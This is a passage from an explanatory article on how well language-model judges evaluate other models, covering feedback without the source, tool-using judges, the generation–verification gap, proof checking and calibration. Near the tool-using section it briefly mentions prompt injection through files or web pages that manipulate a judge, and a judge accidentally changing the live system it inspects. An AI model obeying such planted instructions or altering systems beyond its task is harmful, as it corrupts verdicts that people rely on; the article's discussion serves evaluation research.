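| Bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when given the uninformed judge's reports. When given the bare request, they fixed 98 and broke only 56, because they still had the user's instruction and could reread it. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. The other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. With repeated feedback, the share of requirements met in a subset of 300 responses fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

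A judge that hasn't seen the instruction can be expected to give poor advice, so Kumar and colleagues ran a more realistic version in which the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as happens when a company puts its rules in a hidden system prompt. Revising on the judge's advice still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, whereas simply asking for a revision raised it by 6 points on the same responses. Two repetitions gave nearly the same loss.

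The pattern was less clear on the other two datasets. On HaluEval, the uninformed judge did no worse than a bare request, within the margin of error. On GSM8K, the bare request did by far the most harm, perhaps because the model has nothing to reread in a finished calculation and takes the request as a sign that something is wrong. Informed feedback didn't always help either. Even when Gemini was given the problem statement, its feedback broke 29 correct solutions and repaired only 23 incorrect ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback raised scores on all three datasets, by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K, while uninformed feedback again lowered scores on all three. In these experiments, judges needed the source to give good feedback, but having it was enough for only one of the two.

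### Weaknesses of the study

The study is a company preprint, and its authors wrote down 83 predictions before running the relevant tests. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. Information theory mostly failed to predict which individual cases would benefit from the source. Predictions about broad comparisons did better. The gap between informed and uninformed judges on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth, the harm from reference summaries, and the harm from uninformed feedback on IFEval all met their thresholds. The predictions are recorded in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so outsiders can't confirm when the authors wrote them.

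Several findings come from a single run with one judge, including those about 11% of the source and the three rounds of feedback. The reference-answer results held in three runs, but with one judge and one dataset for each kind of task. No person checked the small model that matched complaints to marked errors, which affects the FRANK figures and some of the RAGTruth figures. The LLM-AggreFact comparison is the best supported because it uses human labels directly and includes all three judges.

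### Judges that gather their own evidence

In all these experiments, someone had already found the right source. When nobody has, as is often the case, the judge could look for evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that carry out explicit checks, such as running code, searching the web or inspecting files, and use the results in their verdicts. Giving several copies of a model different roles and having them vote does not make them this kind of judge.

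A design from Apple and the University of Cambridge shows how such a judge can work. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built it for pairwise comparisons. It proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each of the two responses, such as whether running code would help to assess it. Its answers determine which tools to use: a fact checker, a code runner or a checker for arithmetic.
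2. If neither response calls for a tool, an ordinary judge compares them and the process ends. If only one does, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.
3. The selected tools examine each response separately. The fact checker splits a response into individual claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for support. The code runner can write and execute new tests.
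4. A language model reads the task, both responses and the tool results, and picks the better response.

Findeis and colleagues tested the fact checker on pairs of long answers, one of which contained errors that they had inserted by hand. With a very short prompt, a GPT-4o judge picked the right answer 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. With a more elaborate prompt, which also told GPT-4o to write its own answer for comparison, it reached 78% without the tools and 80% with them. The better prompt alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the tools did. Results on mathematics were mixed. The extra steps also used most of the computation in the experiments, and the verdict on each claim still depends on how a language model interprets the search results.

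Tools don't consistently help when the judge only has to choose between two finished texts. You et al. collected scores on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The best judge that made explicit checks scored 66.7%, while two judges trained to reason without tools scored 67.0% and 67.7%. On RM-Bench, another set, the same tool-using judge scored 83.7%, against 73.9% for the best judge that only reasoned, but four other judges with explicit checks scored below all three that only reasoned. These systems use different underlying models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the tools.

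The case for tools is stronger when the output is an action. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 516 attempts by AI systems at 155 tasks, which included web research, reorganising files, editing databases and working in office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, the judge could explore a computer restored to the state the attempt had left it in. One task was to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The record of the attempt listed mouse clicks and a drag, which don't establish where the picture ended up. The judge found that the picture's horizontal position had changed from 364 to 930, worked out that the centre of the slide was at about 834, confirmed that it was looking at the second slide, and passed the attempt.

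Tools raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score across all tasks from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. F1 combines the share of passed attempts that actually succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge passed. It makes lenient judges look better than they are. On the file tasks, a judge that passed everything would score 0.62, slightly more than either model achieved without tools. DeepSeek-V3.2's true positive and true negative rates, calculated from the error rates Shi and colleagues report, are more informative.

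| Task | True positive rate, without → with tools | True negative rate, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, many items | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.56 → 0.59 |
| Web research, several linked steps | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.79 → 0.64 |
| Files | 0.70 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Slides | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Text documents | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.61 → 0.72 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.81 |

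J rises in every row, so the tools made the judge more informative. But on several tasks, almost all of the gain came from recognising more of the successful attempts. On the file tasks, the judge with tools still passed about half of the failed attempts, and in multi-step research it passed more wrong items with tools than without. Some of the office categories contain only a few dozen attempts, so their figures are rough.

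The model and the surrounding software also matter. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini scored with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when it received tools. GPT-5 mini's score on one kind of web research fell from 0.61 to 0.51 when Shi and colleagues connected it to its tools through a different framework. GPT-5 mini also did better at a medium reasoning setting than at a high one.

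Depending on the task, 40–67% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures with tools came from misreading what a tool returned, and another 11–54% came from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. It rarely picked the wrong tool. In one case, an AI system had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and considered whether both copies had to be moved, but it passed the attempt because moving only one seemed a defensible reading of the task. In another case, the judge read an entire program but never examined the line with the bug. In both cases the judge had access to the evidence it needed, so showing it more would not have helped.

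Gathering evidence also takes more computation and money. A fixed-context judge can return its verdict after one model call, whereas a judge in *AJ-Bench* took more than 20 steps to check a single list of dates against the files it came from. Each office attempt needed its own cloud computer, and Shi and colleagues limited their main comparison to two models with tools because of the budget. You and colleagues also warn that a web page or file may contain instructions that manipulate the judge, an attack known as prompt injection, and that a judge with access to a live system may change it by accident. In the slide example, the judge clicked on the picture whose position it was checking.

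## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A judge can sometimes do better than the model it evaluates even when the only extra information it has is the model's answer. Suppose the task is to find a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and the number itself. A model that tries the prime numbers in order finds one on its 23rd division, at 83. A judge given the answer 83 can confirm it with one division, since 8,051 / 83 is exactly 97. For a product of two 300-digit primes, no publicly known method would find the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but checking a proposed factor still takes only one division.

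Suppose a model is asked when a village bridge opened and answers "14 May 1887", but the judge model never learned the date in training. The judge can confirm that the date is possible, but it can't calculate whether it is correct. Seeing the answer may lead the judge to treat that date as more probable, since the evaluated model may have learned it in training, but a wrong date would have had the same effect.

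The number 8,051 already determines its factors, so the proposed factor saves the judge computation but adds no information. The date of the bridge, however, is missing information that no amount of computation can supply. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives an example from inside a language model where checking saves computation. Finding the most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

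The answers to some computational problems are also hard to check. The length of a proposed delivery route is easy to add up, but the total doesn't show whether a shorter route exists.

### The generation–verification gap

Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, and they measure it in two ways. The first is to let a judge filter a model's answers and see how much the accuracy improves. For an evaluated model f and a judge g, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define

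gap(f, g) = A(f filtered by g) − A(f),

where A is the average accuracy over all questions. The filter works within each question, so a judge can't widen the gap by passing only answers to easy questions. When f and g are the same model, the gap shows how much the model could gain by filtering its own answers.

Suppose the 100 answers in the running example were repeated attempts at one question. Keeping only the answers that the judge passes raises accuracy from 80% to 85.7%, so the gap is 5.7 points. If a is the evaluated model's accuracy on the question, then in general

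gap = a × (1 − a) × J / pass rate.

The gap is therefore positive whenever J is positive. A judge can improve a model's answers without being better than the model at the task, as long as it passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The gap is always small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the example, the relative gap is 5.7 out of 20 points, or 29%.

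The second way is to compare how often a model answers questions correctly with how often it correctly accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Guessing inflates the second rate more, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is rarely right. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict.

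### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

Song and colleagues expected models to be no better at checking trivia answers than at producing them, because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't. They had models answer each question 128 times and judge every answer once. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly. Filtering the answers by the models' own verdicts improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size.

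Davidson and colleagues found that models can find it easier to check a fact than to produce it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models generally learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

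The same pattern appeared in commercial models when Davidson and colleagues asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Models could neither recall nor recognise the facts that people have written about least, could recognise but not reliably recall facts with more coverage, and could do both for the facts with the most. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score of basketball games from around 2013 only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, a J of 0.68. If two people propose different scores and one is right, the model would accept the right score and reject the wrong one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), and do the reverse 2.4% of the time, assuming its two verdicts are independent. The date of the village bridge is one of the least-covered facts, and a proposed date would be more useful for a fact that the judge has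 partly learned.

The two studies may disagree because of where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while in Song and colleagues' study the models judged wrong answers they had generated, which a model would presumably rate as more plausible than most. The studies also used different models and measures.

Models can also be worse at checking an answer than at producing it. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when checking. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with the weekly American music charts, where they were more likely to accept a song that had held the position in question in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten. A judge may therefore accept an outdated answer that it would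 not have given itself.

### The judge has to be able to carry out the check

Sudoku should be ideal for a judge, because the general puzzle is NP-hard to solve but a finished grid only has to be searched for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% of them and gained nothing from filtering its answers. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models saw many examples of mathematics being checked in training but few of sudokus being checked, and couldn't reason well enough to compensate.

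*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A 4-billion-parameter model used its own feedback to improve on puzzles with two or three islanders, but the feedback wasn't good enough to extend this to puzzles with six to eight. A 1-billion-parameter model often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. The paper also cites successful self-improvement in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so there is no fixed size below which checking fails.

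Song and colleagues also varied the judge and the evaluated model separately, within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew as the judge became stronger and shrank as the evaluated model became stronger. They explain the second result by the errors of stronger models being harder to detect. That may be right, but part of the decline is automatic. The judge in the running example, with its true positive and true negative rates unchanged, would produce a gap of 10 points for a model with 50% accuracy, 5.7 points at 80% and 1.6 points at 95%. (How many human labels a weaker judge can save is a separate statistical question.)

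### JudgeBench

If checking were generally easier than answering, a judge should be able to pick the correct one of two answers even when it struggles with the question. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JudgeBench* with difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, producing 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style do little to show which is correct.

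With a short prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly in 50.9% of pairs. A prompt that told it to write its own answer first raised this to 56.6%. With the same longer prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 80.9%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to the judges of late 2026. Even so, o3-mini did much better than the specialised judges in the survey by You and colleagues, which scored about 67%.

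GPT-4o performed better than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as just slightly better than random guessing. They showed each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin on each showing would choose the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs. A score of 50% requires either some ability or guesses that stay the same when the order is reversed.

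Extra reasoning raised o3-mini's score from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest. But in Davidson and colleagues' study, more reasoning made no meaningful difference to how well models verified facts. We would expect these results if reasoning can make up for missing computation but not for missing knowledge.

Tan and colleagues also had models solve the questions themselves. The table gives the percentages for three of the four models they compared.

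| Model | Mathematics, solving → judging | Coding, solving → judging | All questions, solving → judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 → 75.0 | 73.8 → 59.5 | 54.6 → 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 → 66.1 | 88.1 → 64.3 | 64.6 → 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 26.2 | 40.3 → 47.1 |

Overall, models judged about as well as they solved, but they judged better than they solved in mathematics and worse in coding. A wrong mathematical solution often contains a step that a judge can identify as false. To find a bug without running the program, a judge has to think of test inputs and work out what the program would do with them, which may be harder than writing a correct program by a familiar method. The sizes of these differences are rough estimates because there were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs. Random guessing also scores differently on solving and judging,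 so equal percentages don't mean equal ability.

### Judging a question that the judge can't answer

JudgeBench compares averages, so it doesn't show whether a model misjudges answers to the same questions it gets wrong itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *No Free Labels*. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 160 questions about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response using a correct reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases where the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the responses, each giving the majority verdict of five attempts.

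The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the analysts when the judge had to pick the correct one of two responses. It separates the questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | The judge's own answer | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
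| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Kappa is easier to interpret here than in most studies because every pair contains one correct response. If the correct response comes first half the time, a kappa of 0.86 means that the judge picked it in 93% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.16 means 58%. So GPT-4o was close to guessing when it judged questions it had answered incorrectly and could also see its own wrong answer.

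When GPT-4o judged responses to questions it had failed, it mostly lacked the right answer. Its kappa on those questions rose to 0.83 when it had a correct reference (last column), which is evidence that they aren't simply harder questions with wrong responses that would fool anyone. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the analysts better with human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

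Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. An incorrect reference made judges reject many correct responses, and judges could do worse with one than with an unrelated reference or none at all. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers to MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

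### Shared mistakes

A judge that makes the same mistake as the evaluated model will accept the wrong answer, however accurate the judge is overall. This is the main exception to the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

Suppose a judge answers each question itself, passes any answer that matches its own, and is right 80% of the time, like the evaluated model in the running example. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's and spread evenly over ten possible wrong answers, it passes 80% of the correct answers and only 2% of the incorrect ones (0.2 × 0.1), so J is 0.78. A copy of the evaluated model that always gives the same answers is also right 80% of the time, but as a judge it passes everything, so J is 0. The judge in the running example, which passes 12 of the 20 incorrect answers, lies between the two.

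JudgeBench contains evidence of this effect. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than GPT-4o, sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. The other four judges also did worse on the second set, but by only 1 to 7 points. A preference for its own writing (self-preference) can't easily explain the difference, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both answers in each pair of the second set.

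Using a judge from a different company reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, where both were more than 90% accurate, and found that they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. Such overlap also makes a panel of judges less reliable.

### Checking a mathematical proof

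Mathematics has the widest range of checks, from recognising a correct number to verifying every step of a proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level inequality problems. In one type of problem, the model must find the largest constant that keeps an inequality true. For example, the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b is 2. A model could get this answer by trying a = b = 1 and guessing that no other values give a smaller limit. Its answer would match the answer key, but it would not have proved that the inequality holds for all positive a and b.

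Sheng and colleagues first asked a single judge to assess the final answer and the reasoning together. Its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They then split the task among five judges, each with its own instructions.

| Judge | What it checks | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer is equivalent to the one in the key | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toy case | Whether the solution draws a general conclusion from a few examples | 0.91 | 0.91 |
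| Logical gap | Whether a step is missing or unjustified | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Numerical approximation | Whether rounded numbers replace exact ones | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Numerical computation | Whether the arithmetic is correct | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The average F1 is 0.93, including the final-answer judge, which has an answer key and by far the easiest task. The four judges that examine the reasoning average 0.91.

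F1 overrates lenient judges, so accuracy is a useful check. By that measure, three of the four reasoning judges are good, but the numerical computation judge is not. Its precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.98 imply that it recognised almost every case in one class (solutions with arithmetic errors or solutions without them, depending on which counted as positive) but only about 30% of the other. This is surprising because it is the only judge with a tool. A language model extracts the calculations from the solution and turns them into Python code, which computes the results. The code does the arithmetic reliably, but only on the expressions that the language model gives it.

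The comparison between one judge and five isn't quite fair, because the single judge had to reach an overall verdict while each of the others answered one narrow question. A solution counts as correct only if all five judges pass it, so their wrong rejections add up. If each of the four reasoning judges passed 98% of sound solutions, and their errors were independent, only 92% of sound solutions would pass all four. The scores also come from the development set, which researchers normally use while designing a system, so scores may be lower on new problems. And specialised judges can miss kinds of error that nobody wrote a judge for.

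Scores fall sharply under the stricter standard. Across 29 models, an average of 43% of final answers were correct, but only 5% of solutions passed all five judges. o1 fell from 62.5% to 8%. The judges' errors affect these figures, but their error rates would have to be very high to account for most of the drop.

Research mathematics is even harder to judge, because there is often no answer key and few people know the subject. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

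Formal proof checking avoids much of this difficulty. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks every step. The program needs no knowledge of the subject, and neither a confident tone nor the evaluated model's misconceptions can make it accept an invalid step. Barring bugs, its true negative rate for proofs of a given formal statement is 1. Its true positive rate for ordinary written proofs is much lower, because a valid proof can't pass until someone translates it into the formal language.

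In OpenAI's 2026 publication *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model produced new results on ten problems and then translated each argument into Lean. In October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. A result without a formal proof may still be correct, but readers have to rely on experts or fallible judges to check it.

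Even a formal proof establishes only the statement given to Lean, as mvidmar points out in the newsletter *The AI Architect*. If someone means to prove an inequality for all positive real numbers but writes "positive integers" in the formal statement, Lean will accept a proof of the weaker claim. In *Ten advances*, the model that found the arguments also formalised them, and a model that misunderstands a problem might repeat the mistake in the formal statement. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, although the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

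## Can a judge tell whether another model's confidence is calibrated?

A judge can learn little about calibration from a single answer, even with an answer key. Suppose a model states 70% confidence and is wrong. A calibrated model would be wrong in 30% of such cases, and an overconfident model that is right only half the time would be wrong in 50%, so the mistake is only 5/3 times as likely to come from the overconfident model. A correct answer would be 7/5 times as likely to come from the calibrated one. A single answer can prove a stated confidence wrong only if that confidence is 100% or 0%.

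To learn more, an evaluator has to collect many answers given at the same confidence and compare them with correct labels. If the true accuracy at that level is a, the standard error (the typical sampling error) of the accuracy measured on n answers is √(a(1 − a)/n). If a model's 70% confidence is calibrated, 84 labelled answers give a standard error of 5 points. A measured accuracy of 60% would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, while 66% would be only weak evidence. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,100 answers, and every confidence level needs its own set.

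The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving larger bins more weight. Because the differences are absolute, sampling errors in different bins can't cancel, which biases the ECE upward. With 84 answers per bin and an accuracy near 70%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 4 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about this bias and about the effect of bin choice. They also found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

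The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for choosing among four options at random and stating 25% confidence.

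That doesn't prove that all five are poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on discrimination. For example, the first section's calibrated model, which always states 60% confidence, would score 0.24. But a calibrated model's expected score can't exceed 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is a clear sign of miscalibration.

### Can a judge with the same information do better?

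All these tests require correct labels. A judge without them could still read a question, an answer and the stated confidence, and report that the confidence looks too high. The report's value depends on what information the judge has that the evaluated model lacks.

Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let M be everything the evaluated model knows, including the question and its own answer. Suppose the model's confidence p is calibrated to all of that, so that p = E[Y | M], the probability of a correct answer given M. The judge's information, G, includes p but nothing that the model lacks. The law of iterated expectations states that the best estimate from less information is the average of the best estimates from more. So

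E[Y | G] = E[E[Y | M] | G] = E[p | G] = p.

The last step holds because the judge can see p, so its best estimate is the confidence the model has already stated. If the judge reports a different figure q, its expected Brier score is the model's score plus the average of (q − p)². Moving every estimate by 20 points would worsen the score by 0.04.

Being calibrated to all the information a model has is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration, which a model can meet while leaving some of that information unused. In the running example, the model assigned 80% confidence to each of its 100 answers and was right 80 times. Suppose half the questions were about geography, where it was right 90% of the time, and half about arithmetic, where it was right 70% of the time. If both the model and the judge have these rates, the judge can replace each 80% with 90% or 70%, depending on the subject,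 and lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

Now suppose the model's estimate is 70% and a judge with exactly the same information and background knowledge gives 50%. E[Y | M] has only one correct value, so at least one estimate is wrong, and both are wrong if the correct value is 60%. Neither the disagreement nor the correct label for this one answer shows which estimate is wrong, but comparing the model's and the judge's Brier scores on a few hundred earlier estimates with correct labels might.

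A judge that knows everything the model does and more can measure the model's calibration without correct labels, but only if the judge's own estimates are calibrated. On a single answer, a judge that has read the source may rightly put the probability at 5% when the model stated 70%, and the model may still be well calibrated. But if the model is calibrated, the law of iterated expectations implies that the judge's estimates for all answers given at 70% confidence should average 70%. If they average 55%, the model is overconfident by 15 points at that level.

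Better reasoning has a similar effect. A model may be right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence in a proposed factor of a large number, but a judge that does the division can replace each 70% with nearly 0% or nearly 100%. The two numbers determine whether the factor is correct, so a model that had worked out everything its information implies would never have stated 70%. The same-information argument assumes ideal reasoning, and in mathematics and coding, a judge that reasons for longer can often improve on the evaluated model's confidence.

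### Does a model know more about its own success than other models do?

The evaluated model might also have information about its own reliability that the judge lacks. Researchers test this by comparing how well a model predicts its own success with how well other models predict it.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could solve the questions in six benchmarks, and separately had them try. For each pair of models, they checked whether the model more confident about a question also did better on it. The average rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even this weak relationship disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy. Another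 mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, at 0.072, but the reasoning models had often solved its problems while deciding whether they could.

In a second test, Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as the model's confidence. This confidence predicted the model's success with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.73. The average of single replies from all the models predicted success better in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.742 for the average and 0.630 for GPT-4o's own confidence. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average over many models is less noisy than one model's replies, and combining the model's own confidence with the average might still improve the prediction.

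Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict a model's success from features of the reasoning the model wrote before replying, such as length, hedging words and self-corrections. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier matched or beat the model's own confidence. The reasoning therefore contained information that the models' replies left out and their confidence did not fully reflect, so a judge that reads the reasoning may be able to improve on that confidence.

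A model's internal states may also contain knowledge that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained classifiers on their internal activity to predict which questions a given model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's activity did. But the models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of the factual questions, which could hide an advantage. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activity was about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. This subset probably exaggerates the advantage, because only one of the two models succeeds on each question, so any sign of success in the other model's activity leads to a wrong prediction. A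 judge that reads only text has no access to internal activity.

Training models to predict correctness gives similar results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict each other's correctness and their own. In one comparison, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, and in another the two were about equally good. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studies a related skill, predicting how a model's behaviour would change in a different situation. It found that models trained on data about themselves did no better than other models trained on the same data, although earlier studies of this kind had mixed results.

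An outside judge seems to be at little disadvantage compared with the model itself, because how hard a question is for models in general predicts much of a model's success. For the same reason, a judge is likely to be confident about the same questions as the evaluated model, so its agreement is weak evidence that the model's confidence is justified.

### Calibration measured with a judge's verdicts

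Evaluators more often ask the judge only whether each answer is correct, then use its verdicts in place of correct labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers about confidence in generated text. In 61 of them, a program or a language model decided which answers were correct, but only 14 of those 61 compared its decisions with human ones.

Suppose the judge's true positive and true negative rates are the same at every confidence level. The formula for the pass rate from the first section then applies to each level separately. Rearranged, with m as the true accuracy at that level, it becomes

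measured accuracy = (1 − true negative rate) + (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) × m.

This is 0.6 + 0.3m for the judge in the running example, which has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.4. The table shows how a perfectly calibrated model would look when graded by this judge, and how accurate a model would have to be to look perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Measured accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model | True accuracy of a model that looks perfectly calibrated |
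|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 81% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 100% |

The judge's verdicts make the calibrated model look underconfident when it states 50% confidence and slightly overconfident when it states 90%. Another model is right only a third of the time when it states 70% confidence. At that level, the verdicts make it look less accurate than the calibrated model, but perfectly calibrated.

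Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive the same equation for human annotators who make mistakes. They point out that collecting more answers doesn't remove the distortion, and averaging several annotators or taking a majority vote generally doesn't either. If the error rates are known, we can solve the equation for m. For the judge in the example, this means counting each pass as 1.33 correct answers and each rejection as −2. At a true accuracy of 50%, the judge passes 75% of answers, so the corrected estimate is 0.75 × 1.33 − 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.5.

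This correction makes the estimate noisier. If 70% of the answers are correct, getting a standard error of 5 points takes 84 correct labels but about 684 verdicts from this judge, even when its error rates are known exactly. One judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate those rates, because a high pass rate may come from a lenient judge or an accurate model. Lee and colleagues estimate them from cases that people have also labelled.

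Discrimination is distorted too. If the judge's errors are unrelated to confidence among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (share of passed answers that are correct + share of rejected answers that are incorrect − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

In the running example, the first factor is 72/84 + 8/16 − 1, or about 0.36, so a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as about 0.62. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case. That description fits the ranking of different confidence measures, which stays the same apart from noise, but the AUROC values are biased towards 0.5.

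### When the judge's errors depend on confidence

The answers a judge evaluates often express doubt or confidence, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that." If these phrases influence the verdict, the judge's error rates differ between confidence levels, and the equation above no longer holds with a single pair of rates.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to test this. The researchers used GPT-4o to add expressions of doubt or certainty to 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people then checked and edited the results. The judge also received a reference answer, so it didn't need to consider how confident the answer sounded. The table gives the results for 1,000 answers originally written by GPT-4, with and without expressions of doubt.

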